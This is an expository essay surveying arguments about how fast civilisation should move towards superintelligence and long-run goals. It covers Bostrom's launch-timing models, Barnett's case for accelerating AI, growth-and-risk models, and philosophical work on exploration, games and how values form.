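| Each row adds an assumption | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year | 80% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8 months | 9.4 years | No wait | 14.3 years |
| Later years count for 3% less each year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years | 75.8 years |
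| Life after launch is twice as good | No wait | 6.7 years | No wait | 27.1 years |
| Extra life has diminishing value | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years | 31.7 years |

Discounting lengthens the wait because it reduces the value of success. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years and one of 40 years is worth about 18, so success is less than twice as good as the status quo instead of 35 times as good. Making life after launch twice as good restores some of the difference, but making it a thousand times as good changes surprisingly little, because the aim is then to maximise the chance of reaching that life.

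Few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. To account for this, Bostrom uses a curve in the last row on which twice as much life is worth only about 1.7 times as much, so people are less willing to risk the life they have.

Bostrom also considers giving extra weight to people who are badly off, though he doesn't put numbers on it. This would usually shorten the wait, because old, sick and poor people have less to lose from a failed launch and are less able to wait for a safer one. It could lengthen the wait if we think a life is complete at about seventy, since old people would then have little to gain and the young would have a lot to lose. Bostrom rejects that view. He thinks old age seems to add little to a life mainly because it now brings illness and loneliness, which the new medicine is supposed to change.

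### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Safety research is unlikely to progress at a steady rate. Before developers can build superintelligence, safety researchers have to guess what it will be like. Once the system exists, researchers can test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to help with their work. Bostrom expects a burst of progress then, followed by a slowdown as the easier problems run out.

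In one scenario, developers need five years to build the system, and the risk falls by 5% a year in the meantime. If it starts at 50%, it will be about 39% when the system is ready. The risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. The best pause is 1.3 years, which lowers the risk to about 20% while about 3% of people die of ordinary causes. Pausing for another five years would lower the risk by less than five more percentage points, and about 12% of the remaining people would die before the launch.

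This is the "slow to berth" half of Bostrom's advice. The "swift to harbor" half comes from letting the planner shorten the first five years as well. With a starting risk of 50%, it is best to build the system immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, even though the risk at launch is about 26% instead of 20%. With a starting risk of 80%, it is best to take the full five years and then pause for another 2.2. So the advice to hurry applies only if the starting risk is not too high.

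The best length for the pause also depends on what safety tests reveal and on the death rate. When Bostrom adds safety tests to this scenario and leaves the planner unsure of the starting risk, the average pause rises from 1.3 years to 3.2, and the average risk at launch falls from 20% to 17%. If other medical advances had given everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, the best pause for a 50% starting risk would be 6.3 years. People who want more time for safety therefore have a good reason to support research on ageing.

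These figures all assume that somebody can start and stop a pause at will. Bostrom lists many ways a real pause could do harm. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help more. Development may move to secret projects, less careful countries or the armed forces. If computer chips keep improving while AI research stops, progress after the pause could be sudden and more dangerous than steady progress. Enforcing a worldwide ban could also push governments towards totalitarian control.

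A pause might never end. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but keeps putting it off a little longer. Even if nobody procrastinates, whoever is in charge may always be young and healthy enough to prefer waiting.

He worries less about a pause in which the leading developer gives up some of its lead to work on safety, because it ends when a competitor catches up. But he thought any lead at the time was only a few months, well short of the 1.3 years that would be best in the scenario above.

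### How much depends on ignoring future people

Critics objected that almost everyone cares about human extinction for reasons beyond the deaths it involves. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but thinks it could be one part of a more complex view.

Giving even a little weight to future generations greatly changes the results. One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran the baseline model for people who would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, they would wait 11 years to launch instead of eight months. The risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%, and they could still expect to live for about a thousand years.

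The same reader objected to the 97% limit on the grounds that a 97% chance that everyone dies gives the same life expectancy as a policy that is certain to kill 97% of people and let the rest live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find that policy horrifying. Bostrom answered that his simplest model shows only when life expectancy rises, and doesn't show that such a risk is acceptable. He added that there may be a moral difference between killing people and allowing technology to progress. That is a fair defence of the model, but it also means that the most striking number in the paper is little help in deciding whether to take the risk.

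The models also assume that everyone gets the new medicine. If only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got it, average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours.

### Barnett's case for accelerating AI

Barnett reaches a similar conclusion without a formal model. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, he points out that nobody would accept a catastrophic war for its supposed benefits over the next billion years. He thinks AI policy should meet the same standard, and that we can predict only its effects on people alive today with much confidence.

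He also argues that Bostrom's 2003 case for putting safety before speed doesn't apply to an AI takeover. An asteroid that destroyed all complex life might leave nobody to settle the stars, but AI systems that killed humanity could build their own civilisation. Barnett calls this a "catastrophe of replacement", which he thinks would be terrible for the eight billion people alive now but wouldn't destroy the long-run future. He therefore weighs those eight billion lives against the lives that AI could save and improve. He would accept a year's delay that made extinction ten percentage points less likely, but not a decade's delay for one percentage point.

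A crude count of deaths supports both judgments. At Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, while one percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths. If AI could prevent every ordinary death, a year's delay would have to lower the risk by about 0.8 percentage points to be worthwhile. If it could prevent only half of them, about 0.4 points would be enough. Barnett overstates the loss when he says that nearly a billion people would die of disease and ageing in a decade, since at Bostrom's rate deaths from all causes would total about 620 million.

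Readers of the post disputed its claim about replacement. One of them, Denkenberger, argued that the takeover matters for the long run unless a future run by AI would be worth almost exactly as much as one run by humans. Barnett replied that stopping a takeover now might only postpone the loss of human control. Denkenberger answered that Barnett would have to be certain that humans would eventually lose control. In a million-year future, even a 1% chance of keeping control for good is worth as much as ten thousand years of control. Barnett's reply does support his position if that chance is tiny or if both futures would be about equally good.

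Barnett sees no reason why minds running on computers should matter less than biological ones. Dylan Richardson, another commenter, thinks AI minds may be much stranger than Barnett assumes. They might, for instance, have only brief bursts of experience and never build a civilisation. Toby Tremlett added that people could use AI to make a disease that killed everyone before machines could maintain themselves. The power stations would then fail and nothing would replace us, so Bostrom's original argument would apply in full.

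Barnett's last argument is that technologies become safer through use. Aircraft, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely, found out what went wrong and fixed it. He thinks a pause would mostly interrupt this process. The commenter titotal agreed that people adapt as they use a technology, but pointed out that adapting is harder when change is very fast. That favours a gradual release over acceleration. People also have to survive a failure to learn from it, as engineers do when they investigate a plane crash, so this process couldn't correct a mistake that caused extinction. Experience with weaker AI systems could still help, provided their failures resemble those of stronger ones.

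### When staying put is dangerous

The second argument for speed can appeal to people who care mainly about the far future. It depends on how state risk, which builds up year by year, compares with the transition risk of moving to a safer condition.

Suppose civilisation faces a 0.1% risk of catastrophe every year. Over 500 years, the total risk is about 39%. A single transition to permanent safety with a 10% risk would be much better. The annual risk adds up to 10% after about 105 years, so anyone who would otherwise wait longer than that should prefer to make the transition immediately.

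But there may be a middle option between going now and waiting for centuries. Suppose research removes 2% of the transition risk each year. In the first year, waiting lowers that risk by 0.2 percentage points and adds only 0.1 points of state risk. The best wait is about 37 years, by which time the transition risk has fallen to 4.7%. The overall chance of survival is then 91.8%, compared with 90% for going at once. If research removes only 1% a year, the best wait is about ten years.

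McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, made this kind of comparison for superintelligence, guessing that each year of safety research would lower its risk by about one percentage point. Delay would then reduce total risk unless a year without superintelligence added more than about 1% from other dangers. Natural disasters add only about 0.0001% a year, so nearly all of that 1% would have to come from dangers such as engineered diseases and nuclear war. Ord's estimate of a one-in-six existential risk this century averages about 0.18% a year, even with AI included. Delay is safer on these figures, but this conclusion depends almost entirely on McAleese's guess about how quickly research makes AI safer.

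### How growth could buy safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask how faster technological progress in general affects the chance of long-run survival. In their first model, the yearly risk depends only on the level of technology. If a dangerous level carries a risk of 0.2% a year, spending fifty years there adds up to about 10%, and getting through it in 25 years halves that. Faster progress raises risk sooner, but civilisation spends less time at every level, so the total risk is lower.

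This works only if the risk eventually falls towards zero fast enough; otherwise, catastrophe is certain at any speed. Stopping technological development doesn't help in this model, because the risk then never falls. Returning to the technology of 1924 might make the world safer for a while, but if people then redeveloped later technology, they would face another century of nuclear standoffs and dangerous biology.

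The second model gives a reason why risk might fall. Technology of level A lets people consume up to A, but they can consume only a share x and give up the rest for safety. The yearly risk is proportional to A^α x^β. A positive α means technology makes the world more dangerous if people give up nothing, and β greater than α means they can more than offset this by putting all their gains into safety.

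As people get richer, additional consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying, so they spend a growing share of their wealth on safety. The parameter γ measures how quickly additional consumption loses its value. If γ is 1.5, someone who consumes twice as much values an additional unit about 65% less. Survival is possible in this model only if γ is greater than 1. If it is lower, people still want additional consumption too much to spend what is needed on safety for the risk to fall fast enough.

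Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this with 2% growth, a 2% discount rate, a γ of 1.5 and a current risk of 0.1% a year. The risk rises for about 25 years and then falls, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe for ever is about 65%. Jumping ten years ahead would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. The planner doesn't need to care much about the distant future, because wealth alone makes people more careful.

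A gain of 0.7 percentage points is small for a ten-year advance. If Ord is right that advancing everything by a year takes something like a year's work by everyone alive, advancing it by ten years would take something like a decade of everyone's work. Work aimed directly at the largest dangers could probably achieve the same gain with far less effort.

Risk also falls very slowly. With these settings, the yearly risk eventually halves about every 170 years, and would take around 1,800 years to reach one in a million, roughly the level needed for a 99% chance of surviving a ten-thousand-year pause. By then, technology would have grown to about 8 × 10^15 times its present level, and people would be consuming only about a billionth of what they could, though still millions of times more than we do. But if physical limits had slowed technological growth by then, risk might not fall fast enough.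 With these settings, survival is possible only if technology grows faster than the fifth power of time. The model gives a good reason to expect richer societies to take more care, but it isn't good evidence that they will be safe for thousands of years.

Faster growth could still make catastrophe more likely in several ways. The benefit of growth is clearest when every technology that affects risk advances together. If protective tools develop on their own schedule, speeding up only the dangerous technologies can reduce the chance of survival to zero. Governments may also fail to buy the safety their citizens would want. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that current policy falls far short of this even if we discount the future at a normal rate. Much of the benefit of growth in the model comes from bringing strict regulation forward, so people who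 want both faster growth and light regulation can't rely on that benefit.

Transition risk also weakens the argument. If each new technology carries the same danger whenever people introduce it, speeding up the whole sequence doesn't change the total risk, though stopping before the most dangerous one would reduce it. If introducing several at once makes each more dangerous, speed increases the total risk. Good policy could reverse this when one safety measure covers many dangers, such as testing wastewater for new diseases. It would help less when every laboratory has to buy its own safety equipment.

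### A calculation about faster science

Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, weighs the benefits of science against one danger, that it will let small groups engineer deadly viruses. He describes a parent who can stop science for a year. This would delay the start of the danger by a year, but the parent's grandchild would miss the benefits of a year's research. Clancy estimates that these benefits would make the grandchild's life about 0.125% better through higher income and 0.261% better through longer life.

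If the danger adds a yearly risk of death d, an extra year of it threatens both the child and the grandchild. The year of science then loses 2d of a lifetime's wellbeing and gains about 0.386%, so it is worthwhile if d is below about 0.2%. In Clancy's more detailed models, the limit is 0.12–0.15%. He estimates that d is between 0.002% and 0.04%, using a tournament in which subject experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of short-term predictions, debated long-run risks. As long as civilisation survives, the benefits of science seem to outweigh the deaths.

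The answer is much less clear once the end of civilisation is a possibility. The experts' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do. Using the experts' figures in one version of the model, Clancy finds that faster science is harmful if the future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. With the superforecasters' figures, that threshold would be far higher, at roughly 14,000 years if it rises in proportion as the risk falls. This is still a small part of a million-year future. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters' view.

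His parent can reduce the time spent in danger because a pause delays the start of the danger but not its end. This could be right if a defence will eventually come from outside ordinary science, such as from AI developed by private companies. But if the defence depends on the same research, stopping science for a year postpones both the danger and the escape from it, which makes nobody safer. Faster science could even shorten the danger if it brought the defence forward more than the threat. Clancy discusses that possibility too, so it may be most useful to find out which research will provide the defences.

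### Whether the danger ends

All these arguments for hurrying through danger depend on there being a safe state to reach. The belief that we live in an unusually risky period, and that lasting safety will follow it, is often called the time of perils hypothesis. Trammell and Aschenbrenner report that the philosopher David Thorstad thinks people have largely asserted it without a strong defence. If technology has made the world more dangerous so far, it may seem naive to expect it to make the world safer later.

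If the risk of catastrophe stayed at one in six every century, civilisation could expect to survive only about five more centuries, and removing all of this century's risk would add just one more. Civilisation would probably not reach the far future, so the far future would no longer be an overwhelming reason to put safety first. Getting through the present danger quickly would also achieve little.

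Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer their model of rising wealth as one answer. Thorstad criticised the version in an earlier draft of their paper, and they think the current one avoids his criticism. The forecasts Clancy uses also provide some support. Both the experts and the superforecasters expect the yearly risk of an engineered pandemic that kills over 1% of people to be lower later this century than between 2030 and 2050. The experts expect a large fall, from 0.35% a year to 0.05%, but only 14 of them specialised in biosecurity. The superforecasters expect a fall only from 0.06% to 0.05%. These forecasts are weak evidence that the risk will peak temporarily, and they cover decades, whereas a long future needs safety for many thousands of years.

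Thorstad's doubt does much less to weaken the case based on people alive today. Suppose superintelligence provided the new medicine, but a one-in-six risk per century continued whether or not anyone launched it. People who survived the launch could expect about 390 years of life instead of 1,400, and the highest launch risk that still lengthened their lives on average would fall only from 97% to about 90%.

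## The worth of exploration, side projects and slowly formed values

In the comparisons so far, the years before civilisation reaches a good state have mostly counted as a drawback, which people accept in return for lower risk or better judgment. But people also live through those years, and what they do in them may be worth something whatever it leads to. In 1940 the mathematician G. H. Hardy defended number theory, the study of whole numbers, as worth doing for its beauty, and he was pleased that it seemed to have no practical use. In the 1970s computer scientists used it to build a new kind of encryption, which soon protected payments and private messages. A government that had paid only for useful mathematics in 1940 would probably have missed this application.

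Three claims could support giving a civilisation time for work like Hardy's. First, exploration may have instrumental value, or value for what it leads to, because people who explore may find better aims than the ones they started with. Second, it may have final value, or value for its own sake, because exploring may be part of a good life even if people find nothing. Third, values that people reach gradually may have an authority over them that the same values would lack if somebody handed them over complete. Someone can accept any one of these claims and reject the others.

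### Trying out different ways to live

John Stuart Mill made the classic case for exploration in *On Liberty* (1859), which called for different "experiments of living". Because people make mistakes and differ from one another, nobody can tell which ways of life are worth adopting until somebody has tried them. Mill also thought that choosing for yourself develops judgment and feeling, much as exercise develops muscles. Someone who copied a sensible plan of life from the neighbours might avoid every serious mistake and still be a lesser person for never having chosen it.

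Robert Nozick, whose idea of a framework for many communities MacAskill borrows for viatopia, gives another reason against one plan for everybody. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) he lists people as different as the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, the actor Elizabeth Taylor and the baseball player Yogi Berra, and asks whether any one kind of life could be best for all of them. He doubts that anybody could design the right society in advance even if one kind of life were best for everyone, because people and their relationships are too complicated. He would rather let people try many kinds of community, abandon the bad ones and improve the rest.

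Suppose each way of life has a 10% chance of turning out very well, and nobody can tell beforehand which ones will. If twenty communities try independent plans, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 88%, compared with 10% if everyone follows a single plan. People are no better off on average during the trial than under a single plan, but they gain later, when they copy the successful community or move there. They lose that gain if the other communities have already made their arrangements permanent, or if children there grow up never hearing of any other way of life.

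Nozick's framework is itself one plan for everybody, though a much less detailed one. Under it, somebody has to stop communities from conquering one another, and people whose ideal is to make everyone live the same way cannot pursue that ideal.

### Games and other activities worth doing for themselves

Exploration is harder to justify when it finds nothing. Philosophers have studied a version of this problem through games, which people take seriously even though the results usually don't matter.

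In *The Grasshopper* (1978), Bernard Suits defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer wants to get a ball into a hole, a goal that makes sense outside golf. The rules forbid the easiest way, which is to carry the ball there. The golfer accepts the rules because there would be no game without them. In *Games and the Good*, a pair of papers by Thomas Hurka and John Tasioulas, Hurka contrasts this with a farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine. His method is also inefficient, but he isn't playing a game, because he would much rather have the machine.

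Suits named his book after Aesop's fable of the grasshopper who played all summer while the ant worked. He defends the grasshopper by imagining a utopia in which people already have everything they now work for. One inhabitant builds houses by carpentry, although he could order them telepathically, because carpentry takes more skill. Suits argues that everyone there would mainly play games, and that playing games must therefore be the supreme good. Near the end, though, the grasshopper worries that most people couldn't bear to think their lives were only games, and would persuade themselves that their work was necessary.

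Hurka thinks good games are valuable because they are difficult, though he doesn't think they are the supreme good. When we call something an achievement, we usually mean that it was hard to do. Starting a successful business is an achievement, but for most people tying a shoelace isn't. He illustrates the idea with a scoring system. Suppose someone reaches a main goal through two smaller goals, and each of those through two even smaller ones. Each goal scores 1 point, plus 1 for every goal that was directly or indirectly a means to it. The four smallest goals score 1 each, the two middle goals 3 each and the main goal 7, for a total of 17. Seven unconnected goals would score only 7. If the person never reached the main goal, the total would fall to 10.

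If somebody had handed over the main goal, it might have scored 1. On this way of counting, people who are given finished knowledge miss most of the value of finding it. Hurka admits that the scores are artificial, and they also leave out what the knowledge is good for. He also thinks that hard work with an important result is better in itself than equally hard work without one, and that this is why we should admire Nelson Mandela more than the chess champion Garry Kasparov. In Suits's utopia, people could do everything that farmers or doctors do, but they would never feed or cure anyone who would otherwise have gone without.

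Tasioulas replies that the main good in games is play, not achievement. If he is right, an easy pastime could be as good as a hard one, and people would lose less when machines made everything easy. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen finds much of the value of games in the experience of struggling. In *Games and the Art of Agency*, he argues that game designers give players goals and abilities to adopt for a while, which lets them act in ways they otherwise wouldn't. Some players want to win, while those he calls striving players adopt the aim of winning because they enjoy trying to win, and may not care about the result an hour later. In the party game Twister, players who try hard to stay upright find it funny when they fall, but falling on purpose isn't much fun.

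In Nguyen's account, game players can explore without committing themselves. Someone can spend an evening finding out what it is like to bargain ruthlessly or to care only about territory, and then go back to their usual aims. Hurka (2022), in *How Much Are Games Like Art?*, describes Nguyen as claiming that playing a game is like engaging with art, because players can have an aesthetic experience of their own agency. A civilisation could also try out ways of life like this, provided that people could abandon them afterwards.

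Setiya (2014), in *The Midlife Crisis*, calls an activity telic if it aims at an end point, such as writing a book, and atelic if it doesn't, such as going for a walk or spending time with friends. While you are working on the book, you don't have what you want, and once you finish it, that source of meaning has gone from your life. But, as Setiya told MIT News, nobody could "complete the project of hanging out with your friends". He doesn't want people to give up projects. In a passage that *The Meaning of Life; or, How to Avoid the Midlife Crisis* quotes, he suggests taking on a shared project in order to spend time with friends, instead of the other way round.

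A civilisation that treated the best future as a project to complete could have its own midlife crisis when it succeeded. But atelic activities, which have no end point, give little reason to delay that success, since people can walk and talk with friends just as well afterwards.

### What is left to do in a solved world

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, raises the same worry about technology in his essay "High Challenge". He imagines one programmer making a computer game harder while another writes a program to get players past the hard parts. It would be simpler to make the game easy from the start, and simplest to show the player the words "YOU WIN" for ever. He concludes that people need long-run goals that are good to pursue as well as good to reach. We should therefore value whole stretches of history, including the effort in them, and not only their final state.

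Yudkowsky makes an exception for goals that matter mainly because of their results. If a researcher has spent twenty years looking for a cure for cancer and an alien offers to sell them one for thirty dollars, they should buy it, because one patient's suffering outweighs any pleasure the researcher might get from solving the problem.

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what people would do if every problem like that had a solution. In his "solved world", no practical task needs human effort, and people can change their own nature as they like. In a review of the book, Hammerton (2024) explains that Bostrom thinks losing paid work is the lesser difficulty, because a culture that taught people to use leisure well could deal with it. The greater difficulty is that people wouldn't even need effort to improve themselves, since tiny robots could exercise their muscles while they slept and machines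 could put new knowledge directly into their brains.

The Independent reports that Bostrom offers "five rings of defence" against futility. People could enjoy great pleasure, have richer experiences than anyone has now, and do things for their own sake. They could take on artificial purposes, as climbers do on Everest. And some things would still matter because of who did them, such as making a present by hand for someone you love.

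Whether this is enough depends on how strictly we define a real purpose, and in *Book Review: Deep Utopia*, Scott Alexander finds the book's answers less convincing as the standard rises. Climbers can already hire a helicopter to the top of Everest, and that doesn't spoil the climb for those who walk. But the book's suggestions become odd if you want to make a difference to somebody else. For example, one person might promise to be sad unless another climbs the mountain, so that the climb helps somebody. Alexander also doubts that sport would survive, because there would be little point in holding a weightlifting competition if a computer could predict exactly how much anyone would lift after a year of ideal training.

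He prefers an idea that Bostrom mentions only briefly, which is to set aside places where the machines will not rescue anyone. A climber who fell into a crevasse there would die. This restores the danger, but somebody would have to decide what to do if an injured climber changed their mind and called for help.

Bostrom also considers whether life could stay interesting after all growth had stopped. He compares such a life to a "living kaleidoscope", which keeps making new patterns although its rules never change, and adds that some pleasures, such as a cup of tea, hardly wear out. Hammerton notes that Bostrom doesn't explain how to weigh the pleasures of a solved world against a loss of meaning. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz, for example, holds that a meaningful life has to produce something good, and in a solved world nobody's efforts would. Bostrom thinks it may be enough to love and appreciate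 what is good. If so, people lose little by reaching a solved world early, but if Metz is right, they lose years in which they could still have lived meaningfully.

### Values that people grow into

The explorers discussed so far kept the same values while they looked for ways to satisfy them, but exploration often changes what people care about. Agnes Callard, in *Aspiration* (2018), asks how anyone can have good reasons for changing what they care about. A student who takes a course to learn to love classical music doesn't love it yet, so that love can't be what makes the course worthwhile to her. Callard answers that the student already has a partial sense of the music's value and knows that it is only partial. She may promise herself chocolate for sitting through a whole symphony, but she hopes that one day she won't need it. Her work helps to make the new value her own. If a pill had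 given her the same taste overnight, she would enjoy symphonies without having learned what is admirable in them.

L. A. Paul describes a harder case in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences teach people things they couldn't have learned in any other way, and also change what they want. One of her examples is becoming a vampire. Every vampire you know recommends it, but becoming one may have changed what they want, so you can't tell beforehand whether their satisfaction is a reason for you to join them. Having a first child can be similar. Paul concludes that we can't make such choices in the usual way, by comparing how good each life would be for us, but that we can still choose based on whether we want to find out who we would become.

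Callard thinks people seldom change this abruptly. Future parents imagine having children, help look after other people's, and slowly begin to care about the things parents care about. At each stage they can judge the next one reasonably well, even if they couldn't have judged the final stage at the start. A civilisation that changed gradually could also judge each step reasonably well before taking it, but if it changed human nature all at once, it would be as unable to judge the result beforehand as someone about to become a vampire.

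People might hope to skip the slow process of forming values by working out where it would end. Many philosophers hold that it is good for you to pursue whatever an ideal version of you would value, given full information and plenty of time to think. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith tests this view by imagining a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with tiny mirrors and complicated patterns of light. This being can't explain the appeal in terms the present Carlsmith would understand, but insists that making a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. It might have seen something wonderful or lost touch with everything he cares about.

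To settle this, we need to know which ways of improving a person are the right ones. Full information isn't enough, because people who learn the same things in a different order may end up with different values, and information doesn't resolve conflicts between values. Relying on the method of reflection a person already favours may not work either, because people are often undecided about methods and can be wrong about them. Asking which method their ideal self would choose is circular, because we don't yet know which self is ideal. A bad method could also pass this test by shaping the self that judges it. For example, if I brainwash you into caring only about paperclips, I can also make you grateful for the brainwashing.

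Carlsmith thinks reflection can still rule out some values. Most reasonable ways of reflecting may lead to similar values. Even if they don't, none of his plausible ideal selves wants to spend a lifetime eating bricks, so he can safely reject that option. Among the remaining options, he thinks people have to create their values by choosing, and that their ideal selves can only advise them.

Whether an adviser could spare people slow reflection on their values depends on whether people discover values or make them. If they discover them, an adviser who already knew the right values could tell everyone else, although people might still have to do some of the reflection themselves to check that the adviser was right. If people make their values, the adviser has no existing answer to pass on. The adviser could predict what a civilisation would care about after a thousand years on each of two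 paths, but people couldn't work out from these predictions which path to take, and an adviser who handed them a finished set of values would be making that choice for them.

The second view doesn't automatically favour patience. If people make their values, a hasty choice can't be inaccurate, because there was no fact for it to get wrong. Any objection to it must have another basis, for example that a few people made the choice on behalf of everyone, or that those who made it would have wanted longer to think.

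### Humanity's unfinished projects

Some things people value take many generations. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett wrote in 1978 that it would be a shame if humanity's story stopped soon, because it is exciting and involves "some long-term endeavours that aren't yet complete". He didn't think the happiness of people who might exist was a reason to create them, so he couldn't appeal to the happy lives that extinction would prevent. He regarded his attitude as a personal preference. Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, tries to show that other people have reason to share it.

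Knutzen separates the value of continuing a project from the value of bringing it closer to completion. Art is worth continuing, but he doubts that it has a goal it could complete. Science does have one, which is to understand nature systematically. He compares science to a relay race that lasts many lifetimes. The early runners never see the finish, but they share in the result, and people who never ran can still be glad that the team finished. Completing a project has value only if its goal does, so starting a project isn't enough to make completing it valuable.

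Knutzen also argues that this value is distinct from welfare. Suppose humanity could either last a long time with little cultural progress, or last a shorter time and achieve everything it was capable of. People are equally well off on average in both futures, so the longer one contains more total welfare. Many of us would still find the shorter one more meaningful. A critic might reply that a beautiful pattern of lights would be pointless if nobody could see it, and that progress is equally pointless if it makes no one's life better. Knutzen answers that people can take part in science, care about it and find meaning in it, which they couldn't do with the lights. He doesn't say how much weight this value should have against welfare.

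This is a reason to continue, but not much of a reason to hurry. If what matters is that people eventually understand nature, finishing ten thousand years later loses nothing, as long as finishing is no less likely. Permanent stagnation would lose a great deal. As Knutzen points out, the value is also bounded. Once humanity had finished its projects, it would therefore need a different reason to go on, unless it had started new ones. It is less clear what he should say if humanity were given a complete theory of nature tomorrow, because it would have the understanding it was after, but hardly anyone would have done the last part of the work.

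### How much these goods weigh

Someone who thinks mainly about the far future may feel that all of this matters relatively little. In the earlier example, in which a year at today's level is worth 1, even a one-in-a-million risk of extinction means an expected loss of 100. A year of games and side projects can't make up for that, however good it is in itself. So the final value of exploration is a poor reason for civilisation as a whole to stay in danger for another year, though it is still a good reason for a particular mathematician to study number theory, since that probably delays nobody's work on safety.

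After the danger has passed, exploration can be part of the whole future instead of a single year. If a future without challenge or variety would be 10% worse at every moment, leaving them out would lose as much value as adding a 10% risk of extinction. Knutzen's bounded value can't grow in this way, so on the total view it would probably be tiny compared with the welfare of a billion-year future. It would matter more to Bennett, who didn't count creating happy lives as a gain.

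An optimiser can reply that there is no disagreement here. If play, difficulty and variety are good, they are part of the value of each moment, and a planner who maximises the area under Ord's curve will include them. This is mostly right, because a plan that leaves out something valuable is a failure to optimise, not a reason against optimising. Saying that the journey matters is also not enough to defend a slow route, because a planner who counted the journey might still rush to a solved world and then fill it with excellent games.

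The reply doesn't cover goods that don't obviously belong to a particular time. A discovery that completes two thousand years of work may matter because of what came before it, and Ord's framework leaves out value that depends on the shape of the whole. Other goods are hard to get by aiming at them. As Nguyen argues, people can adopt an end temporarily for the sake of the experience, but they do have to adopt it. A planner can provide a chessboard, but the players have to care about winning for the game to be any good. A player who thought all evening about how much valuable struggle they were having would play badly and probably enjoy it less.

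Exploration raises a deeper difficulty if it changes people's values, because an optimiser needs a fixed standard. Suppose people now would rate a civilisation devoted to music at 60 and one devoted to mathematics at 50, but anyone who grew up in either would rate their own at 90 and the other at 30. Music is better by present standards, but whichever civilisation people choose will be better by the standards they end up with. The optimiser can use today's values, or some average of the values people might come to have, but choosing between those methods is itself a decision about values.

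### Suffering and drift

Slow development also harms the people who die in the meantime, many of whom would gladly give up humanity's voyage of discovery for a working medicine. Suits's definition of a game helps explain why the value of difficulty doesn't answer their complaint. Players accept a game's obstacles voluntarily, but sick people never agreed to theirs, and are like the farmer who harvests by hand and wishes he had a machine. Hurka mentions the philosopher G. E. Moore's observation that a perfect world couldn't contain compassion for real pain, which is better than compassion for imaginary pain. It hardly follows that we should keep some pain so that people can feel compassion for it.

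A defender of slow development can accept this and ask for patience only over choices that would be hard to reverse, such as changing human nature or settling on a single way of life. Callard's student doesn't need to be ill or hungry to learn to love music. This position works as long as people can relieve illness and hunger without also making those choices. It fails if the same technology would both cure diseases and make human effort pointless. Those who want to wait would then have to explain to the sick why the delay is worth it.

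Slowness doesn't guarantee improvement either. If a society replaced 5% of its values each century, only about 0.6% of the original ones would be left after ten thousand years, even if nobody noticed a sharp break. People at the end might call the result growth, but that wouldn't show it was, because people who had been brainwashed would say the same. Competition between groups could also push values in a particular direction, which is a separate danger for a long pause.

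Some tests can help tell them apart. Carlsmith considers whether a method of persuasion would have worked with any message. If a speaker could have convinced you of anything, you have less reason to trust what he did convince you of. The test isn't perfect, since people would also have loved a different home town if they had grown up there. It also misses cases that depend on content, such as a novel Carlsmith imagines that contains no false statements but turns its readers into egoists. A kind person might reasonably refuse to read it, even knowing they would be glad afterwards that they had.

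In a comment on the essay, Christiano suggests taking "little baby steps", with each improved version of ourselves approving the next. People could start by removing obvious problems, such as the threat of extinction or destructive conflict, and leave harder questions to their successors. He accepts that even the early steps involve value judgments and can change the balance of power within a group. On Callard's account, a further sign of growth is that people who are learning to value something can usually describe what they don't yet understand about it, while people who are merely drifting may not know that they are changing.

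### What follows for pace

If exploration is valuable only for what it teaches, a civilisation should explore for as long as it expects to learn enough to justify the time and resources, and then stop. It should also welcome any way of learning faster. If machines could work out in a year what people would learn in ten thousand, and people had good reason to trust the answer, there would be no point in taking ten thousand years.

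If exploration is good in itself, people shouldn't stop exploring just because they have found the answer, but it doesn't follow that they should delay finding it. Suppose two civilisations each have a billion years left. One adopts ready-made values immediately, and each of its years is worth 1. The other takes ten thousand years to form the same values itself, and each of those years is worth 0.6 before counting the good of exploring. The slower civilisation loses 4,000 units of value. If exploring is good only while it lasts, it must add at least 0.4 to each of the ten thousand years to make up for that loss. If slowly formed values also make every later year better, because people understand them and regard them as their own, an improvement of about 0.0004% in those years is enough by itself.

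These invented figures also assume that the slower civilisation is equally safe. If moving slowly added a risk of one in a million each year, the civilisation would lose about 1% of its future on average, and every later year would have to be about 1% better to compensate. That is a large improvement to expect from choosing values rather than receiving them, though perhaps not too large for someone who thinks that people who live by received values are missing most of what matters.

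The claim about authority implies that the process has a minimum length, but calendar years may be the wrong unit. Callard's student has to listen to the music herself, even if a machine could quickly list its merits. But if people could think and live a thousand times faster, they could go through ten thousand years of growing up in ten calendar years.

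## What waiting costs in the physical universe

A civilisation that thinks for ten thousand years before settling other galaxies will find fewer of them within reach when it finishes. Space is expanding, so distant galaxies are moving away from ours, and those twice as far away recede twice as fast. Gravity holds together our own small cluster of 55 galaxies, the Local Group, but the distances to galaxies outside it keep growing. According to the standard model of cosmology, this growth is speeding up. Cosmologists attribute the acceleration to dark energy, an unknown form of energy that fills space.

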